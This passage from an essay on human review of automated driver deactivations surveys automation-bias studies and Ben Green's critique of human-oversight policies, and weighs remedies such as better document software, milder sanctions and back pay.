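People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI systems. Doctors given error-free advice from a language model scored about 85% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors in half the cases scored about 73%. The trial was small, but it gives regulators a reason not to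 treat a training certificate as evidence of oversight.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, the experts abandoned an initially correct estimate after receiving wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Giving reviewers more time per file will therefore not always fix a review, although it would help a reviewer who has no time to open the driver's explanation.

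The figure in the pathology study may be much lower partly because the experts formed their own view before they saw the machine's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of arrangement more directly in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people and a task about nutrition. Participants relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a platform that surveys its reviewers about which screen they prefer may well choose the wrong one.

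Explanations alone have had mixed results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, both correct and incorrect. An explanation such as "nine trips exceeded the estimated distance" could have this effect on Ferhat's reviewer, because it is true and makes the flag look justified.

However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found that participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 people in total, including civil servants. Participants had to make a decision about teachers' contracts, which is much closer to a suspension than a mammogram is.

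This counts against the idea that people defer especially to computers. It is less reassuring about review, because people may defer to any confident recommendation, and a colleague's note can mislead a second reviewer just as a fraud score misleads the first. Either way, the reviewer should look at the trips and the driver's explanation and write down a provisional view before seeing the software's result or a colleague's conclusion.

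### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion from research of this kind. He examined 41 policies that call for people to supervise government algorithms, and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask and that the policies make things worse by legitimising faulty systems. An agency can justify an algorithm it would otherwise struggle to defend by pointing to a person who is there to catch its mistakes. When that person fails, the blame shifts from the agency and the software's supplier to an employee.

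Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then be able to examine and reject that justification.

The Krakow litigation gives his argument some support. Uber's 2021 win stood for two years, during which human review did far more to shield the suspension system from legal challenge than to protect drivers from wrongful suspension.

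One reply is that Green's evidence mainly concerns people who oversee a machine's output, whereas someone who handles an appeal receives information that the software never had. In another of the Drivers Union cases, a platform had deactivated a driver over an incident on a weekday, and he could document that he drove only at weekends. A reviewer would not need unusual vigilance to see the mistake. This reply is persuasive for appeals, and for prior review if the driver may respond before the block, but it is much weaker when the reviewer sees only the flag.

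A second reply is that, without the requirement, platforms might well keep their software and dismiss the reviewers, and drivers would lose the only legal argument that has so far restored accounts in Amsterdam. Green could correctly answer that a law can ban a harmful automated system outright, but legislators would have to be willing to pass such a law.

His proposal to require evidence in advance seems the most useful part, and it is compatible with keeping human reviewers. Before a platform may rely on its reviewers, a regulator could ask it to show, with planted errors and an independent sample, that they catch a reasonable share of mistakes. His demand for public approval is harder to apply here, since voters have no say in a private company's fraud rules. Collective bargaining with drivers might be the nearest equivalent.

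### Better software, or a milder sanction

Adding another reviewer does little to help when the rule itself is at fault. During the pandemic, the office that issued for-hire permits around Seattle effectively stopped processing them for four months, and drivers lost their accounts over missing paperwork. A careful reviewer would have found no valid permit and confirmed each suspension. According to Drivers Union, drivers got relief from a temporary halt to permit enforcement at the airport and from changes to the permit process.

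Better software is the right fix for document problems in general. It can remind a driver a month before his licence expires, accept a renewal receipt and show him exactly which page it could not read. That would prevent many of the minor cases that filled Seattle's resolution centre and give reviewers more time for disputes about what happened in a car.

ABC7 Chicago's *Uber deactivation blunder* (2026) found that alleged fraudulent information or documents accounted for just under 20% of Chicago's ride-hailing deactivations in 2024, almost 32% in 2025 and more than 41% so far in 2026. The city's data do not separate justified accusations from mistaken ones, so the rise could come from more forgery or from software that flags documents more readily. An employee who can phone the insurer could check whether a particular accusation is justified.

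A platform can often halve its wrongful suspensions by raising the threshold at which its software flags an account, but it will then miss some real fraud. Missed fraud is easier to accept when drivers pad fares than when impostors drive on someone else's account. For suspected impostors, a fast human check is worth paying for even if it catches only some of the software's errors.

A milder sanction helps every wrongly accused worker, including those who never complain. Uber says it may respond to a problem with an alcohol delivery by blocking the courier only from alcohol deliveries, so they can still carry food or passengers. Suppose such a restriction costs a worker €15 a day, compared with €120 for a full suspension. Over five days, the 1,000 wrongly accused workers would together lose €75,000 instead of €600,000. A better appeal process could not achieve this, because appeals begin after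 the loss has started.

In Seattle, a worker whose deactivation turns out to be unjustified is entitled to reinstatement and back pay, according to Fair Work Center. In the invented example, back pay would restore the €600 lost by each of the 240 workers who win their complaints. The other 760 would get nothing unless the platform identified them itself, for instance by rechecking everyone suspended under a rule it has since found to be wrong.
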